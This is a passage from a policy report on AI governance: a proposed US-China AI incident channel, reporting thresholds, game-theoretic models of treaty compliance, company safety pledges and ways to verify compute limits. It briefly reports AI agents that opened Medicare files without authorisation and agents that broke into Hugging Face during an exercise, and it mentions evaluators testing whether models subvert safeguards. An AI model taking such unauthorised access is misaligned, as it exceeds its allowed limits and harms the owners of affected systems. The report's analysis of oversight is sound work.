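Notice of a planned change should not in itself give the receiver the power to block it. If the receiver needs a veto, the agreement should grant one explicitly. Withdrawal from a whole agreement has separate, much longer notice periods.

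An incident warning also has to persuade the receiver that no attack is under way. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who doubts that Washington or Beijing would know how to give that assurance if an AI agent got into the other's sensitive infrastructure. A government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. Sharing the agent's network addresses and accounts may be more persuasive than any statement, because the receiver could use them to block the agent, and an attacker would lose that access. The attacker might still have another way in, so the receiver would have reason to keep looking.

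### The US-China channel so far

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposed system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed it to Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. The American side kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China would therefore get no warning through this channel of the American changes that may matter most to it. For example, another rule like January's on H200 chips could take effect on the day it is published.

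Trump and Xi agreed to the channel at their Washington summit. The White House released its readout late on 25 September, and the Chinese State Council released its own a day later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ slightly. The White House wrote that the countries had "established" a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and had agreed to set up a channel for "SI incidents". In the Chinese version, the countries agreed on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and the channel was for "AI incidents".

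The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", as Berkowitz reports, but the State Council text kept the ordinary term. The difference is probably harmless in a press release but could cause trouble in a notification rule. An official who took "super intelligence" literally might not report a fairly ordinary agent that had accidentally entered a foreign database. One sentence stating that the two terms mean the same thing would prevent this.

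On 28 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said Beijing was willing to stay in contact with Washington through the intergovernmental AI dialogue and other channels. Wu and Feng (2026), in *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通* (roughly, "Foreign Ministry: willing to stay in contact with the US through the AI dialogue"), also report that he insisted the United Nations should be the main venue for governing AI.

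Bessent gave the fullest American account on 10 November, at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), he said that Trump had directed the dialogue and that the two countries planned a channel for rapid warnings about serious incidents. He expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) ("Bessent: US to focus on 'super intelligence' in talks with China at the Shenzhen APEC meeting") also mentions a risk-notification channel and an exchange of testing norms. Learning how the other side tests its models is useful, but it doesn't tell either country when the other is about to release a particular model.

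A second report, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), describes Bessent's idea that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. This leaves out the other half of the 1971 arrangement, in which a government reports what it has detected but can't explain. Public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear which incidents would qualify and what kind of notice each side would give. A promise to set up a channel also doesn't commit either side to using it, which was the weakness of the 1963 memorandum.

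The Shenzhen summit of 18 and 19 November produced the unwritten understanding on military decisions but did not visibly settle any of these issues. Bessent and He did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting there on the channel or the dialogue, and the status of both was unclear in December, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which draws on South China Morning Post reporting.

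The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported that the two governments had confirmed a dialogue for 27 November. There seems to be no public report that it took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue begins") describes the September talks between Bessent and He as the first round and the preparations for the next as part of the two countries' trade consultations. If that is correct, a tariff dispute unrelated to AI could delay work on the incident channel.

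Before the Shenzhen summit, VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. Others interviewed for the article would have counted even an exchange of information about recent incidents as a success in November.

The channel is also used only after an incident. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What the China-US AI dialogue should discuss next", Caixin, 2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Advance notice would be a modest start, because the two governments would only have to tell each other when a release or test was coming, without agreeing on safety standards.

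### Which incidents should count

In comments to VOA, three experts suggested thresholds for reporting incidents. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, would include cases where an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should quickly be told of any incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

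Triolo's test is easier to apply, because a company can tell fairly soon that its agent has entered a system without permission. Taken literally, though, it covers even break-ins between companies in the same country. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Both companies are American, but the break-in involved internet resources "in either country", so Washington would have had to tell Beijing. A narrower rule could apply only when an agent has crossed a border or is likely to.

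Chan's test would produce fewer alerts, but someone has to assess the harm before sending one. An agent that enters a hospital network and changes nothing for a week would not yet qualify, even though a warning would help most during that week.

The two tests could work together. Unauthorised access across a border would trigger a short message between technical staff, serious harm would trigger a fuller warning between governments, and a threat to nuclear command would be reported directly to the leaders, as Sisson proposes. The governments would still need to decide which incidents belong in each category. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether an "incident" includes a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wants the two governments to align their definitions of AI accidents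 and decide which ones they must report, according to The Free Press Journal.

### Where 84 days went in the Australian case

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened files without authorisation on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the access in August, and the Australian government received notice on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Australia has no part in the US-China channel, but the same sequence of events could occur between any two countries.

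| Stage | If OpenAI found out on 1 August | If OpenAI found out on 31 August | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From access to discovery | 44 days | 74 days | Better monitoring by the developer and the portal's operator |
| From discovery to notice | 40 days | 10 days | A legal deadline for the company, then an interstate channel |
| Total | 84 days | 84 days | |

At least 44 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew it had anything to report, and a channel between governments could not have shortened that period. It also could not have eliminated all of the remaining 10 to 40 days, because a government must know about a breach before it can report it to another. If Washington learned of the breach only when Canberra did, a channel would have saved no time. If OpenAI had told Washington on the day of discovery and officials had then waited until 10 September, a channel with a strict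 deadline could have saved nearly the whole interval.

For this reason, Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Gong has also called for mandatory reporting.

If a law had given OpenAI three days to tell Washington, and an agreement had given Washington one more day to tell the affected state, notice would have arrived four days after discovery and 48 to 78 days after the access. That would have been 6 to 36 days sooner, mostly because of the domestic deadline.

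A channel could help with detection if the state receiving warnings could also use it to ask questions. If the operator of a portal noticed strange traffic, its government could send the time and network addresses to the other government, which could ask its companies to search their logs. This would work only if the operator noticed something and the companies had kept the logs. The channel would also have to carry more than a state's warnings about its own models.

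The breach would have met Triolo's threshold if it had occurred between the United States and China. It might not have met Chan's, because opening files doesn't necessarily cause serious physical or economic harm. A government that had adopted only Chan's threshold could therefore have kept quiet about the breach without breaking any promise.

### Unanswered calls and deliberate silence

On 4 February 2023, immediately after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, although the two militaries had had a telephone link since 2008. Its defence ministry later said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Beijing may have thought that taking the call would make the shootdown look acceptable.

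A written alert is harder to refuse than a call between ministers. The technical desk can acknowledge receipt automatically and begin blocking an AI agent even when the politicians are not speaking. The agreement could state that acknowledging an alert does not mean accepting the sender's account or conduct. Alerts would not get leaders to talk to each other, but most AI incidents could be handled without such talks.

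The sender may also prefer silence. Let *D* be the harm to the sender from admitting an incident, *S* the harm if the other side discovers it unaided and realises that the sender hid it, and *p* the chance of that happening. Silence does the sender less expected harm whenever *p* × *S* is less than *D*. If *D* is 2 and *S* is 10, a government that considers only the harm to itself will stay silent when it puts the chance of discovery below 20 per cent. A missile launch is almost certain to be seen, so announcing it does little extra harm, but an AI agent that reads some files and leaves may never be noticed.

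Governments could lower *D* by agreeing not to treat a prompt warning, by itself, as an admission of hostile intent. The protection should cover only the warning, or a state could attack, report an "accident" and claim immunity. Domestic reporting laws raise *p* because more people know about the incident, which makes a cover-up more likely to leak.

### False alarms and exposed secrets

A low threshold for giving notice catches more real incidents but can hide them among false alarms. Suppose monitors examine 1,000 suspicious events in a month, of which 10 are serious. If they catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the other 990, the other government receives about 59 alerts, only 15 per cent of which are real. Its staff may soon stop treating alerts as urgent. If the monitors wrongly flagged only 0.5 per cent, about two-thirds of the alerts would be real. A government could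 warn quickly without seeming to raise false alarms if it marked early messages as unconfirmed and promptly withdrew any that proved wrong.

Accurate notices can fail too. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a rocket launched from Norway, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. It was a scientific rocket, and Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. A notice about an AI test has to reach the people who watch networks and airspace as well as the foreign ministry.

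A useful warning can also give away secrets. Explaining how an agent got in may reveal a flaw that the sender's own systems share, and explaining how the agent was caught reveals what the sender's monitors can detect. Triolo thinks a US-China channel could stay useful when tensions are high, but that its durability depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The 1988 approach would help, because the sender reports the affected systems, the times and the addresses to block without disclosing its methods. Reporting a stolen model is harder still when the suspected thief is the government receiving the report, since that government would learn that the theft had been noticed, so these cases might need a different route.

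It is harder to leave information out of advance notices. A launch notice could omit the missile's design because the receiver mostly needed to know that the launch was a test and where the missile would come down. A notice that a training run will start in March can omit the training method, but a rival most wants to know what the finished model will be able to do, and the sender may not know that. According to The Free Press Journal, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned at a December forum in Hong Kong that the companies building leading models may be unable to tell in advance when one will cross the limits set for it. The sender could therefore promise in the notice to send an update if an agreed test shows that the model is more capable than expected.

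## Bargaining over a change: concessions, reciprocity and shifting power

A government notified of a planned change may want something in return for accepting it. The two sides then have to decide what to trade, who moves first and whether either can take its concession back.

### What to trade, and in what order

The simplest trade is between concessions on the same issue. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. The two sides could not agree on a number, so later that year they signed a narrower treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections. Rivals arguing over a training cap could likewise trade a higher cap for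 more inspections, or keep the old cap only for the kinds of training that both can monitor.

If no trade within the issue satisfies both sides, they can link it to another. Suppose State A would gain 5 from a higher training cap and State B would lose 3 by allowing it. B would gain 6 from a tariff cut and A would lose 4 by granting it. Neither would make its concession alone, but making both leaves A better off by 1 and B by 3. Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett set out this logic in *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* (1979). The October 2025 deal between Trump and Xi linked American export controls to Chinese rare earths in this way.

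A linked limit can fail for reasons unrelated to it. In January 1980 Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay considering SALT II, a treaty limiting American and Soviet nuclear arms, because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan. A and B could guard against this by writing the new cap to stay in force if the tariff deal ends, but A would then have less reason to keep its tariffs down.

The two sides can also make concessions at the same time or in turn. If they act at the same time, neither has to take the risk of going first, but they must agree beforehand on a date and on what counts as an equal concession, which may take months. Taking turns is quicker to start, though the side that goes first may get nothing back. That risk is easier to accept if the first concession is small or reversible.

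A state that loosens a restriction on access to AI often can't reverse the change, because it can't recall chips it has sold or a model that others have copied. A swap of chips for a promise of restraint is lopsided because the buyer can drop the promise at any time. The seller could reduce the imbalance by delivering the chips in instalments or by renting out computing power that it can cut off.

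### Osgood's small announced steps

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to begin when neither side trusts the other enough to negotiate a swap. He called it graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One government publicly announces a small step, carries it out on the promised date and invites the other to respond with a step of its own. It doesn't require a promise to respond before it acts, and it keeps taking small steps for a while even if the other side doesn't respond. The other side must be able to check each step, and no step may leave the first government unable to retaliate against an attack. If the other side responds, the steps get larger. If the other side exploits them, the first government resists firmly but without escalating.

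Such a step could offset the suspicion that a request for a looser limit arouses. In the hypothetical case at the start of this report, a request raised a rival's estimate of cheating from 10 to 25 per cent. Suppose the requesting state also opens a data centre to visitors, which an honest state would do 80 per cent of the time and a cheater 20 per cent. The estimate then falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.60), or about 8 per cent, below the original 10 per cent. A step that a cheater could take just as easily would not change the estimate.

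On 10 June 1963 John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Less than two months later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the test ban. In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated that year's exchange of gestures as a trial of this kind of approach. The case is suggestive, but Kennedy also said in that speech that the three governments had already agreed to talks in Moscow, so the treaty might have followed without his gesture.

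Osgood's method suits AI rules that are public. If Washington suspended a pending chip rule for 90 days, Beijing could confirm the suspension by asking any exporter. The method works less well for restraint that outsiders can't see, such as a decision not to start a training run.

### Conditional cooperation and the cost of late detection

The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied how cooperation can last between players who gain by cheating each other. For the tournaments he describes in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), he invited specialists to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against one another many times. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, won both tournaments, the first with 14 entries and the second with 62. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod attributed its success to four qualities: it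 never cheats first, retaliates at once, forgives, and is easy for other players to figure out. A government that wants these benefits has to tell its rival in advance how it will respond to a breach.

Axelrod's payoffs can illustrate how long an AI limit might last. In each round, each of two states gets 3 if both keep the limit and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. The discount factor *d* is the weight a state gives to the next round relative to this one. Suppose a state that discovers cheating never cooperates again.

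1. Keeping the limit for ever is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, which adds up to 3 / (1 − *d*).
2. Cheating brings 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*).
3. Keeping the limit is at least as good if 3 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*).
4. Multiplying both sides by (1 − *d*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so *d* must be at least 0.5.

Suppose the victim takes *L* rounds to notice. The cheater gets 5 in each of those rounds and 1 afterwards, which is worth [5(1 − *d^L*) + *d^L*] / (1 − *d*). The condition becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d^L*, so *d^L* must be at least 0.5, meaning that a payoff at the time of discovery must count for at least half as much as the same payoff today. If detection takes four rounds, *d* must be at least 0.84, and if it takes twelve, 0.94.

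The discount factor also reflects doubt about whether the agreement will last. If each round is a month and the states are otherwise perfectly patient, a limit with four-month detection can hold with up to a 16 per cent chance each month that the agreement collapses or stops mattering. With twelve-month detection, the maximum is only about 6 per cent. Faster detection, which depends on technical monitoring, therefore helps most when the agreement's future is in doubt. An end date further weakens the incentive to comply. If Finke's five-year agreement ended for good and cheating took a year to discover, nobody could punish cheating in the final year.

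The payoffs in this example are illustrative and do not measure anything about AI. The model allows only full compliance or full cheating and gives both states the same stakes. It shows that cooperation can last but not that it will begin, because if each state expects the other to cheat, both will cheat whatever the discount factor *d*. It also makes the harsh assumption that retaliation is permanent. Under tit for tat, *d* must reach two-thirds even when detection takes one round, because a cheater can make amends and then cheat again.

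The largest omission is probably false alarms. If monitors wrongly report a breach in 2 per cent of months, the chance of at least one false report in a year is about 22 per cent, and permanent retaliation would then end an agreement that both sides had kept. Under tit for tat, one mistaken retaliation can also set off a long series of others. Axelrod suggested answering with slightly less than the original offence so that the exchange dies down. After a suspected breach of an AI limit, a state could suspend one inspection right and leave the others in place.

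### When discovery comes too late to matter

In the basic game, the cheater loses its advantage once it is discovered. The commitment problem arises when the cheater keeps that advantage, because then even perfect detection may not deter it. If the cheater gets *x* in each round after discovery, keeping the limit is at least as good as cheating only if *d^L* ≥ 2 / (5 − *x*).

| Cheater's payoff per round after discovery | Minimum *d* if discovery takes 1 round | 4 rounds | 12 rounds |
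|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no lasting lead) | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 3 or more | None is high enough | None is high enough | None is high enough |

Once the lead is worth as much as cooperation, better monitoring can save the agreement only if it reveals preparations early enough for the other side to stop the cheater from gaining the lead.

James Fearon made commitment problems one of his main explanations for war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two states can fail to reach a bargain that both prefer to war, even if they know each other's strength, because one of them would have reason to break it later. Robert Powell developed the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which traces the problem to large, rapid shifts in power.

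Suppose two states have 100 units of benefit to divide in each of two years. If State A breaks the limit now, it expects to win 70 a year, minus a one-off loss of 10, for a total of 130. If it waits a year, State B will be stronger and A could win only 30, minus the same 10, so B would need to offer A only 20 in the second year. Even if B gave A all 100 in the first year, A would get only 120 by waiting, so it breaks the limit at once. Both would do better if B gave A all 100 in the first year and 35 in the second, but B can't credibly promise the 35 because it will have no reason to give that much once it is stronger. If A could still win 50 after waiting, B would have to offer 40 in the second year, and A could get up to 140 by waiting.

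The state that expects to weaken is the one tempted to leave an agreement early. It may ask for a looser limit before its position gets worse, and its rival may see the request as part of a plan to pull ahead.

### Whether AI creates such a lead

Rapid AI progress could create this problem if a leading developer's systems help it build better ones before anyone catches up. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. As progress speeds up, a rival that stays a year behind falls further behind in capability.

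A leader that is progressing faster may still lose its lead, because followers can copy published methods, hire its staff or steal its models, and better training methods make old capabilities cheaper to reproduce. A lasting lead would probably require the leader to improve faster than everyone else for years or to use its systems to hold rivals back, and nobody has shown that a lead in AI brings about either.

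Daley thinks the United States and China are most likely to accept mutual warning of large training runs when neither can be sure that a temporary lead would last. A state confident of winning a lasting lead would have little reason to accept monitoring. In the game, suppose a cheater gets 4 in each round after discovery if it gains a lasting lead and 1 if it doesn't. If it puts the chance of a lasting lead at one in three, its expected payoff in each of those rounds is 2 and cooperation can survive. At two in three, the expected payoff is 3 and no discount factor is high enough to sustain cooperation. An agreement could therefore collapse because officials came to think a lasting lead was more likely, even if neither side had cheated.

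Smaller steps can keep each shift in power manageable. The parties could raise a training cap tenfold in six steps, multiplying it by about 1.5 each time, with a review after each step. Neither would gain much from a single step, and either could stop if the other cheated. But this works only if capability grows fairly smoothly, because if one of the steps produced a breakthrough, stopping afterwards would be too late.

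Shared benefits, such as medical discoveries or access to models, make cooperation more valuable. If sharing them raised the payoff from 3 to 4 for keeping the limit, and the post-discovery payoff were 3, the condition would be *d^L* ≥ 1/2, so an agreement that was impossible before could work. But the leader could break its promise to share once it no longer needed its partner, unless the partner already had its own copy of what it was due.

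Physical limits reduce what a cheater can keep. Daley suggests monitoring during training, because a warning about a prohibited run comes too late once someone has trained and copied the model. The mutual off-switches that Scher and colleagues discuss would go further and rely less on promises, but each government would have to accept that its rival could use the switch during an unrelated crisis.

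One-sided limits may make the problem worse. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The controls may preserve an American lead, but they also give China reason to expect to fall further behind while it keeps its promises, which would put it in State A's position.

### Anthropic's conditional pause

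Companies face a similar problem. Anthropic's earlier safety policy required it to pause training more powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Tech Times' *Anthropic Rejects Pentagon Contract Changes, Claiming It Loosens Core AI Safety Policy* reported that the company removed this requirement in February 2026. Anthropic argued that stopping while less careful rivals continued could make the world less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

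A rule that a developer will pause only if it has a significant lead depends on its competitor's position, not on whether the competitor shows restraint. If two developers followed this rule, they would never both pause, and if they were about level, neither would, even though a close race may be when a pause is most useful. A reciprocal promise to pause if the other did would at least allow both to stop, although each would need a way to check that the other had.

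Anthropic's reason is still serious, because a company that pauses alone may lose customers and influence without slowing the industry. But the new condition is a weak promise to outsiders, who would need to know both how dangerous Anthropic's model was and how far ahead the company was to check it.

### The matched evaluator pledges

In September 2026 Amodei tried a small step that did not depend on competitors. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access so they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the idea good and said his company would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

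Both companies have since given evaluators access, but on different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun receiving such access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team has six people, who have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may challenge those redactions publicly without revealing what they cover.

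On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
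| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their safeguards | Agreed models, periods and questions; OpenAI selects the staff it may interview |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly its monitoring | Agreed access and resources; the second assessment was not yet final |
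| Transluce | OpenAI | Internal alignment tests that follow training | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The restrictions on Apollo are significant. *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (Infobae, 2026), a Spanish-language report on the agreements, says that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence published with them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's own summary, which adds that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say publicly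 that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, welcomes the projects but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. That seems right for ongoing, employee-like access, since the Apollo and Transluce projects are short and all the work has an agreed scope. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking the assessments to the White House accord, which does not promise employee-like access, so the company could comply with the accord without fulfilling Altman's pledge.

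Anthropic has come closer, but it excludes model architecture, which is important to anyone studying how a model works. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, written in December, Mowshowitz thinks neither company has delivered the full promise, partly because both want to protect intellectual property. CNA also reports that both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more flexible.

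It is too early to judge what the embedded teams have found. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, but it had also reviewed earlier Anthropic risk reports, before the pledge. In October, before OpenAI announced the new agreements, METR also published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. The test found previously unknown weaknesses, so outside scrutiny can evidently be useful without permanent access.

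The pledges led both companies to act within about two months, but their concessions were unequal because they had not agreed on what "employee-like" meant. Amodei could have included specific minimum terms in his offer, covering the length of access, the systems included and the right to publish, so that Altman would have had to accept or reject them.

### Talking without signing

Some critics want to keep US-China diplomacy at this informal stage. *AI Dialogue with China*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, recommends continuous dialogue, voluntary norms and crisis channels but opposes signed limits. It argues that a treaty restrains a party that complies while benefiting one that cheats or withdraws, especially when cheating is hard to detect.

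R Street Institute bases this warning on two cases. After Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty system in the 1930s, the other members had navies planned around limits that Japan no longer accepted. The Soviet Union secretly built a vast biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The institute believes that AI has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage, and that a research programme that complied with a treaty would look the same as one that broke it.

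The biological weapons case is better evidence against signing a treaty without inspections than against signing one at all. The convention had no standing system to check compliance, and the Soviet Union could have hidden the same programme behind a voluntary norm. Daley also thinks large training runs are reasonably visible for now, because they need many chips and a lot of electricity. If he is right, some limits could be easier to check than the R Street Institute assumes.

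One advantage of unsigned restraint is that a government can drop it quickly if it suspects cheating, so an honest party loses less time. But a promise with no agreed text gives the other side little to check. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced large withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar steps eight days later. This was much faster than negotiating a treaty. However, the two leaders set up no inspections, and when American officials later said Russia had not kept all its promises, they had no agreed procedure for settling the matter.

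It can also be hard to tell whether an informal promise has been revised or abandoned. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety protections by the time it reached the third. When it released a model under the third level in May 2025, it had not met that commitment in its original form, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The main version history did not explicitly mention that the commitment had been removed, though a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but it did not have to notify anyone else or get their agreement.

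The naval case also shows how a signed limit can loosen in response to a rival. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, whose limits stayed in force until the end of 1936, so the other members had two years' warning. In 1936 Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty with a clause that let them exceed its limits if a country outside the treaty did. When Japan refused in 1938 to say whether it was building larger battleships, they raised the maximum size from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. The clause let them respond legally to suspicion without proof, but by the time they used it, Japan had already begun the *Yamato*, which would displace about 64,000 tons.

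## Verifying limits on chips, training and access to models

States that revise an AI limit would need to establish where the other side's chips are, what those chips are running, which model the other side offers to users, and who the users are. Otherwise they would be guessing, as the naval powers were about Japan's battleships in 1938.

Loosening a limit can make it harder to verify. Suppose two states have banned all large training runs and then agree to allow medical ones. Under the ban, inspectors only had to confirm that a data centre couldn't train a large model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to do this without seeing anyone's code. Engineers give a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to anything outside the group. The slow connection can carry a chatbot's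 answers but not the much larger volume of data that groups of chips exchange when they train a model together. Once medical training is allowed, its developers need fast connections between groups, and inspectors have to examine the training itself to tell a medical model from a forbidden one.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' job into four questions. Did the declared work happen as declared? Did it comply with the rules? Are the declared chips also doing undeclared work? Does the state have chips it never declared? The study draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews. RAND, an American research organisation, published it as a working paper before formal peer review.

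A cheater will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 90 per cent of the time but a hidden data centre only 30 per cent of the time, a sensible cheater builds the hidden data centre. The chance of detection is then 30 per cent, and getting better at catching false declarations would not raise it.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six sources of evidence, which they call layers. Any one of them would be enough to answer all four questions if it worked fully, so using several would guard against the failure of one. The layers are meant for activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

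Security features inside the AI chips would give the most exact evidence. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software. Confidential Computing lets a program work on data that even the chip's operator can't read. A chip with both features could record the code, data and model it used. These records would expose false declarations and unreported runs on declared chips, but they would expose undeclared chips only if every chip also needed a regularly renewed licence to work. The records would include a company's most valuable secrets, so they would stay encrypted and inspectors would receive only test results.

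Baker and colleagues doubt that these features are robust enough in current or next-generation chips. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' hardware security, and manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw in chips they have already sold. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Chinese inspectors would also be relying on equipment from the country they were inspecting, because American companies design most of the chips in American data centres.

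Network taps are separate devices that copy some of the data passing between chips or servers. Inspectors would compare this data with the work a data centre had declared, and they might catch one that was training a model while claiming to answer users' questions. The copied data could include parts of the model, so both governments would have to vet the taps and analyse the data on computers that neither could tamper with. Storing all the traffic from one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the taps would probably have to take random samples.

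Taps on individual chips would require new hardware. Baker and colleagues say that reconstructing exactly what a cluster did from its traffic is an unsolved problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the traffic without a processor that both sides trust. Even if this works, inspectors would still have to interpret the recording.

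Analog sensors would measure the chips' power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals from outside. A site that used more power than its declared work needed might also be running something else. The readings disclose fairly little by themselves. But inspectors also need to know that the declared work is genuine, which could mean re-running parts of it on a secure cluster. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved technical problems and expect significant margins of error. At a site with 100,000 chips, an error of 1 per cent is 1,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days.

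Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use. An employee could report any kind of breach, including a hidden data centre. Inspectors would regularly meet staff in person, so that an employer couldn't easily silence employees, and the agreement would limit what reports could cover to protect unrelated secrets. Large projects have many potential whistleblowers. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. A government could reduce the risk of exposure by giving secret work to a small, closely watched group, which could be smaller still if AI did more of the research.

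Interviews might also catch people who intend to hide a breach. If a government invents a harmless purpose for a cluster, its engineers, accountants and electricians all have to tell the same story. Interviewers can keep to agreed topics to protect other secrets. The method is simple and has precedents in other inspection regimes, but its reliability depends on how well people can lie, and Baker and colleagues do not claim to know that.

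National intelligence agencies can intercept communications, recruit sources or break into networks without the other state's permission. They could find any of the four kinds of breach, and they already have the people and equipment. The inspected state cannot control what they learn, which may be far more than they need to check compliance. An agency may also be unable to show other governments its evidence without exposing a source, so those governments would have to take its word.

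The three verification layers that states could use soon all depend on people, while those that could measure computing directly still need years of work. Baker and colleagues describe the layers' readiness in words. Scher and Thiergart give rough estimates of how long, from November 2024, a partly different set of tools would take to be ready.

| Mechanism | Estimated time to prepare | What the inspected state has to give up |
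|---|---|---|
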